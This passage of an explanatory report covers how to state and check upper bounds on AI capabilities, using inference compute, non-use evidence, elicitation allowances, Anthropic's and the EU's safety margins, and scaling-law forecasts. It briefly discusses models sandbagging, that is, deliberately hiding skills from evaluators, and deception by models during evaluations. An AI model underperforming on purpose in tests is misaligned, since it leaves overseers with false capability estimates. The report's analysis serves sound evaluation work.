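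A measured speed gives a tighter bound than a theoretical ceiling, but it goes out of date quickly. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, Nvidia claims that software alone raised one system's output by a factor of 2.7 in six months. The FLOP ceiling for a given model and set of chips already allows for such improvements.

Newer chips are also narrowing the gap between the ceiling and real output. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's inference capacity for agents grew 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.6× for 8-bit arithmetic. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026 and the 90% interval as 4.2× to 5.1×. The underlying index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context in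 memory and adds about 1,000 more. By this measure, one GB300 is worth eight H200s, and Blackwell chips provide 73% of the world's agent capacity but only 50% of its peak arithmetic. The index measures potential, and in a check with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half of what the index predicted.

Scaling up the number of tokens agents produced in mid-2025 by the growth in arithmetic would have given a bound for mid-2026 that was too low by a factor of about 1.8. The difference may shrink, because Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. Nvidia's next step, from the GB300 to the VR200, should multiply capacity per chip by about 2.2 instead of eight.

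### How many chips each developer has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five developers used at the end of 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines as 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. The last two columns of the table show the formula's results for the top of each interval, assuming that every chip runs a model with 100 billion active parameters at 30% utilisation and that a model uses a million tokens to do an hour of human work.

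| Developer | H100-equivalents, central estimate | Top of 90% interval | Most tokens a day | Eight-hour days of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 2.19 million | 560 trillion | 70 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 2.55 million | 650 trillion | 82 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 1.72 million | 440 trillion | 55 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 1.64 million | 420 trillion | 53 million |
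| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.70 million | 180 trillion | 22 million |

The ceiling for OpenAI is about 30 times the 19 trillion tokens a day that Epoch AI estimated a few months earlier. Part of the difference is deliberate. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, but a developer could switch those chips to inference, so a bound on what it *could* do has to include them.

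The chip counts vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power, which Epoch AI converted into 1.74 million H100-equivalents using Nvidia's sales in each period. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gave a similar figure, 1.64 million. The figure for Anthropic depends mainly on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors.

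Even the top of an interval can leave out chips that run a developer's models. The OpenAI figure probably excludes those Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these may add around 25%, and at most 50%. Developers can also rent more chips. The five together probably used less than half of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so a bound based on its fleet in December could be four times too low a year later. If a model's weights are public, the bound has to include every chip that anyone can devote to it.

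### Amount of work and difficulty

*GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, distinguishes an increase in the number of "digital workers" from an increase in the share of tasks they can do. Inference capacity limits only the number of workers. One copy of a system that can design a working drug may need only a few hours to do so, even if ten million copies of a system without that ability would fail.

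A fleet bound is therefore almost useless for harms that take a single success. The largest budget in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of short hacking tasks was 50 million tokens per attempt. One such attempt would use about four millionths of the example fleet's daily capacity, and two thousand would use less than 1%. The attacker's own budget is a much tighter limit than the fleet's capacity.

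The bound is more useful for claims about scale, such as how many jobs AI could take over within a year, though even there it may rule out little. Epoch AI wrote in the subtitle of an October 2026 essay that the compute under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. The bound also offers little reassurance to people who fear that AI will speed up AI research. Epoch AI put the combined staff of the leading developers at around 10,000, and not all of them do research, so a small part of OpenAI's fleet would outnumber them. Whether those digital workers could do research depends on their skill.

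### The argument from non-use

People often reason that if a system could do some valuable task, somebody would be using it for that by now. The argument combines six premises, each of which can fail:

| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Somebody has tried | People gave up on the task with an older model and never tried again |
| It pays | Running the system costs more than the result is worth |
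| It is allowed | The developer's filters, an employer or the law prevents it |
| It is reliable enough | One failure in ten is too many, and checking takes as long as doing the work |
| Enough time has passed | Firms need a year to change how they work, and the model is four months old |
| The result would be visible | Attackers hide what they do, and companies keep useful methods secret |

Let s be the probability that a real capability would have shown itself by now, which requires all six premises to hold. If the system has the capability, the chance of seeing nothing is 1 − s. If the system lacks it, seeing nothing is certain, leaving aside false reports. By Bayes' rule,

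odds after silence = odds before × (1 − s).

Suppose an estimator starts with even odds (1 to 1) that the system can do the task. If s is 60%, silence lowers the odds to 0.4 to 1, a probability of 29%. If s is 20%, the probability falls only to 44%.

High values of s are hard to justify because s is the product of six probabilities, one for each premise given that the ones before it hold. If each is 90%, s is 0.9^6, or 53%. If each is 80%, s is 26%. For silence to lower the probability of the capability from 50% to 5%, s would have to be about 95%, and each premise would need a probability of more than 99%. Silence is more helpful when other evidence already makes the capability unlikely. An estimator who starts at 10% and takes s to be 60% ends at about 4%, but most of that confidence comes from the starting point.

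Waiting longer for signs of a capability helps only if they would appear with time. Suppose that 60% of real capabilities of this kind eventually become visible, and that the other 40% stay hidden because the people who use them have reason to keep quiet. An estimator who initially gave the capability a 50% chance of existing should never go below about 29%, however many years pass without any sign of it.

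The importance of the reliability premise depends on the performance level in the claim. If no company relies on a system, that may be evidence that it will succeed in at most 80% of cases, but it is almost no evidence about whether the system could succeed once in a hundred attempts, which may be enough for an attacker.

### Cybercrime, mathematics and office work in 2026

The polling company Ipsos and Epoch AI asked US adults about cyber incidents in June 2026, around the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and again in September. Epoch AI found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced one. This is weak evidence that the newest models can give criminals little help, because only about three months had passed, developers try to block criminal use, and the victims may be companies, or people who do not know they were attacked.

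A poll can also miss a real change. If each poll had asked 1,000 people and 10% had reported an incident, the difference between the two polls would have had a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. The polls would probably have missed a rise from 10% to 12%, even though that would mean roughly five million more victims. With s at 20%, the polls would lower a 50% probability to 44%. The hacking tests described earlier, in which models completed tasks that take a skilled person many hours, are much stronger evidence in the other direction.

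Whether a use is allowed can also change suddenly. Epoch AI finds that open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months. Filters may explain why nobody has misused a closed model, but half a year later users can remove the safeguards from an open model of similar ability.

Evidence that people aren't using AI can go out of date within months. According to Epoch AI, 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in April 2026, and 25% did in August. Someone who inferred in April that AI was of no use to most research mathematicians would have had to revise that view by August. New models, wider adoption and a greater willingness to admit using AI could all have contributed to the increase, and the percentages don't show how much each one did.

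In the same count, 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. A single such contribution, once other mathematicians have checked it, raises the lower bound on what the system can do. This inference is firmer because it needs none of the six premises, and it holds however many people tried and failed and whether or not the work was profitable. An observer still has to find out how much of the work the AI did and how much help it had, which an acknowledgement may not make clear.

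Use and results can also grow at very different rates. By early October 2026, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month. Earlier in the year, the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI tools made research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times in January. The periods differ and the speed-up is one person's estimate, but spending on agents is a poor measure of how much more the researchers accomplish. A rapid rise in tokens or lines of code shows that people find the system worth using for something, but estimating what it can accomplish requires looking at finished work.

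### Limited capability or slow diffusion

AI systems get near-perfect scores on many tests but do only a small share of the world's paid work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), explain much of this gap by slow diffusion. On their account, a new method has to become a product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work, which takes years or decades however quickly the method improves. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and routines around them. If this explanation is right, low use today is weak evidence of what current systems can do.

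The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued the opposite in a December 2025 essay. If AI systems could replace human employees, he reasoned, companies would adopt them faster than they hire people, because a system can read all of a company's documents in minutes and carries none of the risks of a bad hire. Office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and AI companies earn a tiny fraction of that. Patel attributes the difference to abilities the systems lack.

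Anthropic's revenue supports part of his case. Epoch AI reports that the company's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as demand for AI in programming boomed. Customers can evidently adopt a system very quickly when it does something they want, so slow diffusion cannot explain every case where a system goes unused.

Revenue is a seriously flawed measure of capability, though, because it depends on price as well as on the work done. Epoch AI estimates that a debugging task that takes a programmer an hour costs an employer $50 to $100 in wages, while GPT-5 could do it for $1 to $10. AI revenue from the task would then be between a fifth and a hundredth of what the same work earned before. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a fixed level of performance has also fallen 13× a year since 2023. A task that costs $500 today,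 and that nobody bothers with, might cost about $40 next year.

A shortage of chips can hold revenue down too. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens grows about 10× a year and the supply from a fixed model about 3.4×, though it stresses that the demand figure is uncertain. Anthropic has responded to high demand by cutting users' quotas at busy hours. Some uses may therefore look unwanted, or beyond the system's ability, only because the chips went to other uses.

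The two explanations lead to different predictions where little hinders adoption. If diffusion is the main obstacle, AI should already be doing whole jobs wherever people are keen to use it and free to do so. Epoch AI is such a place, and in November 2026 it tested six models on real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that led Epoch AI's index of general capability. Such a test is much better evidence than an absence of reports, because someone tried to use the models for the work, nothing prevented them from doing so, and the result is public. The result still depends on how well Epoch AI set up the models, and the test covers only one organisation's tasks.

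Slow diffusion may still better explain why AI is not used for smaller pieces of work. According to a survey on Epoch AI's economy page, one in five US workers now gives AI some tasks that would otherwise go to other people. Many others probably have similar tasks but have not tried giving them to AI. For whole jobs, limited capability seems the more likely explanation, at least where direct trials have failed. An upper bound has to hold under either explanation, so an estimator without such trials should assume that diffusion is slow and treat non-use as weak evidence of limited capability.

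### Usage logs

Developers hold records of millions of conversations, but these are imperfect evidence of what their systems can do because users mostly ask for things they expect to work. Someone who got a poor answer to a difficult question last year may never ask it again, even after the developer has replaced the model with a far better one. Filters, prices and quotas keep other requests from reaching the system.

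Ordinary logs also contain very little evidence about what a model would do for someone prepared to use far more tokens than the average request does. That average is around 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output, according to a report from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The UK institute's longest attempts at its short hacking tasks used more than 7,000 times as many tokens.

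Suppose that one request in 100,000 requires an unusual skill, and the model succeeds at 20% of these. A log of a million requests should contain about two successes, and has a 14% chance of containing none. If only one request in a million requires the skill, the chance of finding no successes is 82%, even though the model's ability is the same.

When a log contains no successes at a task, the upper limit on the success rate depends on the number of attempts, not the size of the log. If ten of a million requests involved the task and all ten failed, the method from the section on direct testing gives a 95% upper limit of 26%. That limit applies only to users who ask in the same way, with the same tools and patience, as those ten. Testing the model on the task a few thousand times would reveal more than another million ordinary conversations.

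## Combining the estimates into one stated bound

An estimator has to combine the figure for training compute, the rate of progress and the allowance for elicitation into one claim. In a hypothetical example, outsiders estimate that a closed model's training compute was 10^25 FLOP, give or take half an order of magnitude. The developer trained the model a year after the latest data used for the available capability boundary, and a year of better methods multiplies effective compute by 3 to 6. Further elicitation is equivalent to multiplying compute by 5 to 20. Each range is a 90% interval, so there is a 5% chance that the true value is above its upper end.

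### Adding the ranges

The factors multiply, so their logarithms add.

| Part | Range | log10 of range | Midpoint | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^25 | 24.50 to 25.50 | 25.00 | 0.50 |
| A year of better methods | 3 to 6× | 0.48 to 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Further elicitation | 5 to 20× | 0.70 to 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Taking every upper end gives 25.50 + 0.78 + 1.30 = 27.58, or about 10^27.6 effective FLOP. For the true value to be that high, the estimator would have to be badly wrong about all three parts at once. If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel, and the half-widths combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

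26.63 + √(0.50² + 0.15² + 0.30²) = 26.63 + 0.60 = 27.23,

or about 10^27.2. If the errors in the logarithms also follow bell curves, the true value has a 5% chance of exceeding 10^27.2 and about a 0.5% chance of exceeding 10^27.6.

The errors may not be independent, though, because a secretive developer might have both more chips and a better training recipe than outsiders suppose. If the three parts always rose and fell together, the chance of exceeding 10^27.6 would be 5%, so an estimator who suspects a common cause should use that higher figure. Most of the uncertainty comes from training compute. Knowing that it was exactly 10^25 FLOP would lower the bound that assumes independence to 10^27.0, while knowing the rate of progress exactly would hardly change it.

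### When the result bounds nothing

Turning effective compute into a bound on performance requires a curve that relates it to scores. Zhang and colleagues fitted their boundary to base models that took up to roughly 10^24.8 FLOP to train. The invented model is slightly outside that range even before the estimator adds any allowance, and 10^27.2 is about 270 times the top of the range.

The MMLU-Pro boundary is 56.3% at 10^24 FLOP. Mertens and colleagues found that scores rise by 0.79 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. Extending the boundary at that rate by 3.23 powers of ten gives a rough estimate of 94%. Their slope describes average models and nobody has tested it at this much compute, so even 94% is not secure.

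A bound is useless if it lies above every level at which someone would act differently. If a developer would add safeguards at a score of 80%, a bound of 94% doesn't help it decide whether to add them. On competition mathematics, where the best small models score above 90%, the same calculation doesn't rule out any score.

### Counting the same gain twice

The calculation above is too pessimistic because it counts some gains twice. The first overlap is between elicitation and the boundary, which Zhang and colleagues fitted to post-trained models and which therefore already includes the fine-tuning of the time. If the 5 to 20× measures improvement over a plain base model, applying all of it counts that fine-tuning again. Gains from tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts are not counted twice, because the leaderboard tested models without them.

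How much to deduct depends on the test. On MMLU-Pro, where post-training adds little, the overlap is small, and a factor of 2 is a reasonable guess. The overlap is larger on mathematics and instruction-following.

The second overlap is between elicitation and the rate of progress. The 3× a year figure covers only pre-training, while the 6× figure comes from the benchmark scores of finished models and so also includes a year's improvement in post-training. An estimator can use the lower rate and keep the full elicitation allowance, or use the higher rate and reduce the allowance. The ratio of the two rates suggests reducing the allowance by another factor of 2, though the studies behind them also differ in other ways.

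With both deductions, the elicitation range falls from 5–20× to 1.25–5×:

| | All upper ends | Independent ranges | Rough bound on MMLU-Pro (independent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With double counting | 10^27.6 | 10^27.2 | 94% |
| Without it | 10^27.0 | 10^26.6 | 91% |

Correcting the double counting cuts the result to a quarter of what it was but moves the bound by only three points, and 10^26.6 is still nearly 70 times the top of the fitted range. For a model of this size, the correction does not make a bound based on resources alone usable.

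The estimator can state a bound for a smaller model. For one trained on 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP (for example, 7 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens), the same ranges give an upper estimate of 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, with a 5% chance that the true figure is higher. At 10^24, the boundary curve is supported by data and gives a score of 0.563. Up to 4% of later models may exceed the curve. The two chances add up to at most 9%, so the estimator can claim with about 90% probability that the model will not score above 56%.

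Deducting too much makes the bound too low, so the estimator should deduct only overlap they can show. They can do this by listing every technique in the elicitation allowance and noting which ones were already applied to the models used to estimate the curve and the progress rate. The uncertainty Eli and Joel noted about combined enhancements is another reason to leave some margin in the allowance.

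A single factor for progress can also be wrong for models of a particular size. When Zhang and colleagues tested newer open models on competition mathematics, they found that the boundary had risen mainly for high-compute models, with little sign of a general rise among small ones. A factor of 6× could therefore be too low on mathematics for a model of 10^25 FLOP.

### What a direct test changes

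Running the invented model on MMLU-Pro removes most of the uncertainty, because the score already reflects the developer's compute and methods. The estimator no longer needs figures for either and only has to allow for elicitation that the testers did not try.

Suppose the model scores 70% with ordinary prompting. An allowance of 5× adds 0.79 × log10(5) ≈ 0.55 to the log-odds, which gives a bound of 80%. If the testers had good reason to think others could achieve a gain of 20×, the bound would be 87%. Both are lower than the 91% bound from resources and depend on a much shorter extrapolation.

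The test-based bound, unlike the resource-based one, assumes that the model did not sandbag. Redwood Research accepts that some underperformance may remain after elicitation, as long as a safety margin covers it. The 5× allowance can serve as that margin for ordinary shortfalls in prompting. It offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides a skill, because the size of that gap is unrelated to the usual gains from elicitation.

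A test can also expose a mistake in the resource estimate. If the model scored 95%, the bound of 91% would be false, and the estimator would have to look for uncounted chips, a stronger teacher model or test questions in the training data. A model's failure on a dangerous task is harder to use, because the 3/n limit covers only attempts like those the testers made. The estimator has to add the elicitation allowance before comparing the result with a bound from compute.

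### Choosing among several bounds

The score now has two upper bounds, 91% from resources and 80% from the test. If both are certain, the combined bound is the lower one, 80%. The same rule works for hard limits on compute. If a developer's chips could supply at most 10^27 FLOP and its budget could pay for at most 4 × 10^26, the developer can use at most 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

Choosing the lowest of several uncertain bounds makes the stated bound more likely to be too low, because the lowest tends to be the one with the largest downward error. If three bounds each have a 5% chance of being too low, the lowest has up to a 15% chance. To keep the total at 5%, each would need a chance of about 1.7%. The estimator can avoid this problem by deciding which bound to rely on before seeing the numbers.

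The lowest bound is also unsafe to use if it applies to different people or a different threat. A limit on what novices achieved in a laboratory does not limit what experts could achieve. Redwood Research distinguishes elicitation that bounds what people could get a model to do from elicitation that bounds what the model might do when something in deployment triggers dangerous behaviour. Reporting only the lower of those two results would leave one of the threats without a bound. And if the lowest figure comes from a low-effort test, it may be low only because the testers gave up early. In that case the higher, resource-based bound is the one to report, even if it is too high to rule anything out.

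### Safety margins and re-testing at Anthropic

Developers face the same problem when they decide how far below a dangerous level a model has to score and how soon to test again. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's earliest method set fixed numbers: a 6× buffer between current models and a dangerous capability, 1% of compute for elicitation, and a three-month interval for evaluations.

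After a year, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, dropped both the 6× buffer and the 1% rule. Anthropic instead committed to matching the effort it expected from attackers and to estimating informally how further scaling and research would change the results. It would carry out a full assessment after a 4× growth in effective compute, which covers new and larger models, or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements, which covers models whose weights have not changed but whose users have learned to get more out of them.

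The invented model shows why a single buffer is hard to set. The buffer has to cover both the elicitation that testers missed and any growth before the next test. With 5× for elicitation and 4× for growth, the buffer would be 20×, more than three times the old one.

The same arithmetic gives an alert level, set below the danger threshold, at which the developer takes further action. Suppose the danger threshold on some test is 80%, and scores on it respond to compute as MMLU-Pro scores do. An allowance of 5× puts the alert level at 70%, and an allowance of 20× puts it at 59%. Testing more often allows a higher alert level and so fewer false alarms, but Anthropic found that a three-month testing cycle left its teams too little time to improve their methods.

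Anthropic has used such an alert level. Version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) turned a threshold for a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help into a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would not automatically require the safeguards themselves. People can disagree about whether a threshold is only an alert level. In the online discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic argued that the company's report on Claude 3 Opus had wrongly treated a real threshold as a mere "yellow line". A reply from the company's side called this a difference in terminology. A developer can prevent such arguments by publishing both levels, and what follows from each, before the test.

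Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still allowed deployment under existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

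Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. In version 3.4, effective from July 2026, the 4× rule appears only in the changelog. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, it will publish an analysis whenever it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish one after determining that the risks of misaligned behaviour or automated research significantly exceed those analysed before.

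The new wording lets Anthropic respond to a change that effective compute would not reflect, such as a better scaffold. It also makes compliance harder to check, since outsiders could in principle have calculated a 4× growth in compute but have no number to check for "significantly".

### The European Union's terms

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) deals with margins in more detail, though it gives no numbers either. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The outside estimate for the invented model is exactly 10^25 FLOP, so the model may or may not fall under the Act's presumption for models above that threshold.

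Developers who sign the Code define risk tiers in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They then apply a safety margin when they judge whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate" and take into account:

- improvements in capability after the assessment
- "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments"
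- the chance that someone gets round the safeguards

For the second item, developers consider how often such judgments have been wrong before, which they cannot learn by testing the current model.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the elicitation requirements in the Code's appendix. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must match both the abilities of likely attackers and the expected use of the model. Examples include fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and more compute at test time.

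Signatories also choose trigger points for lighter tests throughout a model's life, which can depend on time, training compute, inference compute or who has access. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes both lighter and full evaluations in its example framework based on the Code.

Before release, the developer must state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold. It must update its report if any of these conditions occurs, if further post-training, new tools or more inference compute materially change what the model can do, or if better evaluation methods cast serious doubt on the old results. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months.

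One of the exceptions to the six-month rule applies if the model's capabilities have not changed since the last report. Developers should read that exception narrowly, because new elicitation methods can raise a model's capability even if its weights stay the same.

### A template for reporting a bound

A reported bound should make clear what it covers, how the estimator reached it and when to stop relying on it. The claim lapses on its expiry date even if nothing has gone wrong, and the trigger events cover changes that need attention sooner.

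The example uses the invented model's test-based bound. The estimator lowers the probability from 95% to 90% because the conversion from compute to score is itself uncertain.

| Item | What to state | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version, access and whether users can change the weights | October 2026 version, public interface, weights unchanged |
| Task | Test, scoring and number of attempts | MMLU-Pro, one answer per question |
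| Users and budget | Skill, time and money | Two experienced researchers, three months, $20,000 |
| Methods covered | Latest publication date | Public before 1 April 2027 |
| Bound | Level and probability | At most 80%, with 90% probability |
| Best result so far | Score and how testers got it | 70% with ordinary prompting |
| Allowances | Each factor, its source and any overlap removed | Up to 5× for elicitation; training compute and methods already reflected in the score |
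| Main assumptions | What would make the bound invalid | No sandbagging; scores respond to compute at the published rate |
| Expiry date | Last day on which anyone should rely on it | 1 April 2027 |
| Events that require a new estimate | Observable changes, with numbers where possible | Any score above 75%; new weights or tools; a published method with a gain above 5×; theft of the weights; evidence of sandbagging |

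## Checking bounds against later results

Even many results below an upper bound can't prove it right, because the next user may have a better method. A single result above the bound shows that it was too low, but doesn't discredit an estimator who claimed only 90% probability, since about one such bound in ten should fail. People can, however, test the method behind the bounds. If an estimator has issued many bounds in the same way, others can compare the share that failed, called the exceedance rate, with the rate implied by the stated probability.

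### Keeping a record

The estimator publishes each bound with a date, the test version and the scoring rules before the results exist. Until the bound expires, somebody logs every result above it and checks whether the people who got that result kept to the stated budget, methods and access. If a bound covers what two researchers can do with $20,000, a team that exceeds it by spending $2 million has not refuted it. The log should also record who tried to beat the bound. If nobody tried, the fact that the bound held is no evidence about the method, and the estimator should leave it out when counting how many bounds held.

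A bound has to be checked on the same test it was stated for. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite of software tasks from 170 to 228, and its estimates for existing models changed, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. A bound stated for the old suite could have failed on the new one even though the model had not changed.

Suppose the record contains 20 independent bounds, each with 90% probability. If the method is sound, about two should fail, and there is only about a 4% chance that five or more will, so five failures are a good reason to distrust it. A record with no failures is only weak evidence that the bounds fail less than 10% of the time, because a method with a 10% failure rate has a 12% chance of producing such a record. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, an estimator needs 29 bounds in a row without a failure.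 To show that it is below 2%, the estimator needs 149. A developer that issues four bounds a year would need more than seven years to collect 29, so estimators will have to pool their records.

Bounds also tend to fail together, since one new scaffold can invalidate a dozen of them in a month. The correction for correlated test prompts therefore applies here too. If 20 bounds fall into four groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they count as about seven independent bounds. Zhang and colleagues probably have the largest published record of this kind. They checked each period's capability boundary against the next period's models, but only about three months ahead.

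An estimator could get a perfect record by always giving a bound of 100%. The pinball loss, which Zhang and colleagues used to fit their curve, can penalise this. For 90% bounds, it adds 0.9 for each percentage point by which a result exceeds the bound and 0.1 for each point by which it falls short. Suppose nine systems score 60% and a tenth scores 85%. Bounds of 100% for all ten give a total loss of 37.5. Bounds of 80% give a total loss of 22.5, so they are the better set even though one of them failed.

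### Re-testing old models with new methods

The strictest check on an elicitation allowance is to take a model with a recorded score, apply methods developed since then, and measure how much the score rises. The weights are the same, so training compute cannot explain the gain.

Three cases from earlier sections come close to this. The table compares each with the bound an estimator would have got by using the relation between compute and MMLU-Pro scores to add a 20× elicitation allowance to the first score.

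| Model and test | First score | Bound with 20× allowance | Score with a better scaffold or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer-overflow cases | 5% | 13% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public ARC-AGI-3 games | 13.3% | 30% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 58% | 62.2% |

All three bounds would have failed, which suggests that a factor of 20, converted with a slope from a test of knowledge, is too small for tasks in which a model acts in many steps and the scaffold matters more. These cases don't give a failure rate, because people wrote about them for their large gains. In each case, the better method appeared within about a year of the model's release, so they don't show what several years of new methods would add.

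A deliberate re-test is possible only if the model's weights are public or its developer still runs the old version. The testers should first reproduce the original score, in case the scoring has changed. They also have to keep the new methods from supplying the answers. A scaffold with web search can find solutions posted since the first test, and examples written by a newer model may contain the test questions. New questions of the same difficulty avoid both problems, if the testers also run the old methods on them.

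### Whether small training runs predict larger ones

Developers often predict the scores of a large training run from those of smaller runs. The accuracy of these predictions shows how far beyond its data a fitted curve is reliable.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether scores improved smoothly as models got better at predicting text (that is, as their loss fell). Scores did so on only 18 tasks (39%). On others, they fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no visible trend. Results also depended on the set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, followed an erratic curve in one study and a clean one in another that differed in details such as the number of answer options.

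Part of the explanation is how multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into scores. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and the best wrong answer 10%, while a larger model gives them 30% and 35%. The larger model puts more probability on the right answer but gets the question wrong. Predicting accuracy therefore also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured this effect in five model families in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). On a set of school science questions, the raw probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options, that share fell to about 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relation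 further.

Other researchers have had more success. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For each test, they fitted the curve

−log Q = A / C^α,

where Q is accuracy after a correction for guessing, C is training compute, and A and α are constants. If Q is 50% at some amount of compute and 60% at ten times as much, the curve gives 69% at a hundred times as much. Curves fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP predicted scores on twelve tests for runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error of 2 percentage points. Predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss roughly tripled the error, because mistakes in the first step carried over into the second.

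For an upper bound, the largest error matters more than the average. The largest error in this study was 5.6 points, on a test of school mathematics. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that they give no calibrated prediction intervals, so anyone estimating a bound would have to work out a margin from the errors.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) replaced the loss with measures of how well a model's predictions match an expert's written solution. They feed the solution to the model and record, for example, how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five predictions. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps, so these measures can improve before the test score does. An estimator could use that improvement as early warning of a capability that direct tests do not yet show.

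Patel and colleagues tried this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developer published snapshots from throughout its training. From the first 80,000 training steps, they predicted its scores on ten tests at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for predictions from compute. But the new measures gave the best prediction on only five of the ten tests, and on one they were off by 6.9 points while the prediction from compute was almost exactly right. The forecasts also cover only one training run of one model, and the study did not test tasks in which a model works as an agent.

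How carefully developers tune the small runs also affects the result. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with many different hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as how far each step adjusts the weights. With 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they saw no scaling law for the loss. One appeared with 64, and with 256 it was accurate up to about ten times beyond the fitted sizes. Further out, estimates from different samples of runs diverged because each implied a different lowest loss at unlimited scale. The invented curves in the section on attainable scores diverged for the same reason.

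In each of the favourable results, one team controlled the data and the training recipe, extrapolated by a factor of about 20 at most, and looked only at pre-training. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted their curves only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. When they trained on web text alone, performance on programming and mathematics stayed at chance, so their curves hold only for a given mixture of data. The unfavourable results come from a wider range of tasks and from comparisons between set-ups. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, and they warn that it fails when the training data change.

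An outsider bounding a competitor's next model usually doesn't know its data or training recipe. A developer knows both, but changes them between models and then adds post-training, which the favourable studies mostly did not try to predict. The extrapolation is also short, since a factor of 6.7 is about 14 months of growth if the largest training runs grow 5× a year.

### Forecasts that were too low and too high

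In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult competition programming problems. Models reached 33%. The median prediction was far too low, but a median is not an upper bound. Judging the experts' upper bounds would require the 90th or 95th percentile of their forecasts.

Models in 2026 also exceeded the UK AI Security Institute's trend for hacking tasks, in which the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. An upper bound based on that trend, with no margin for a faster year, would have been too low.

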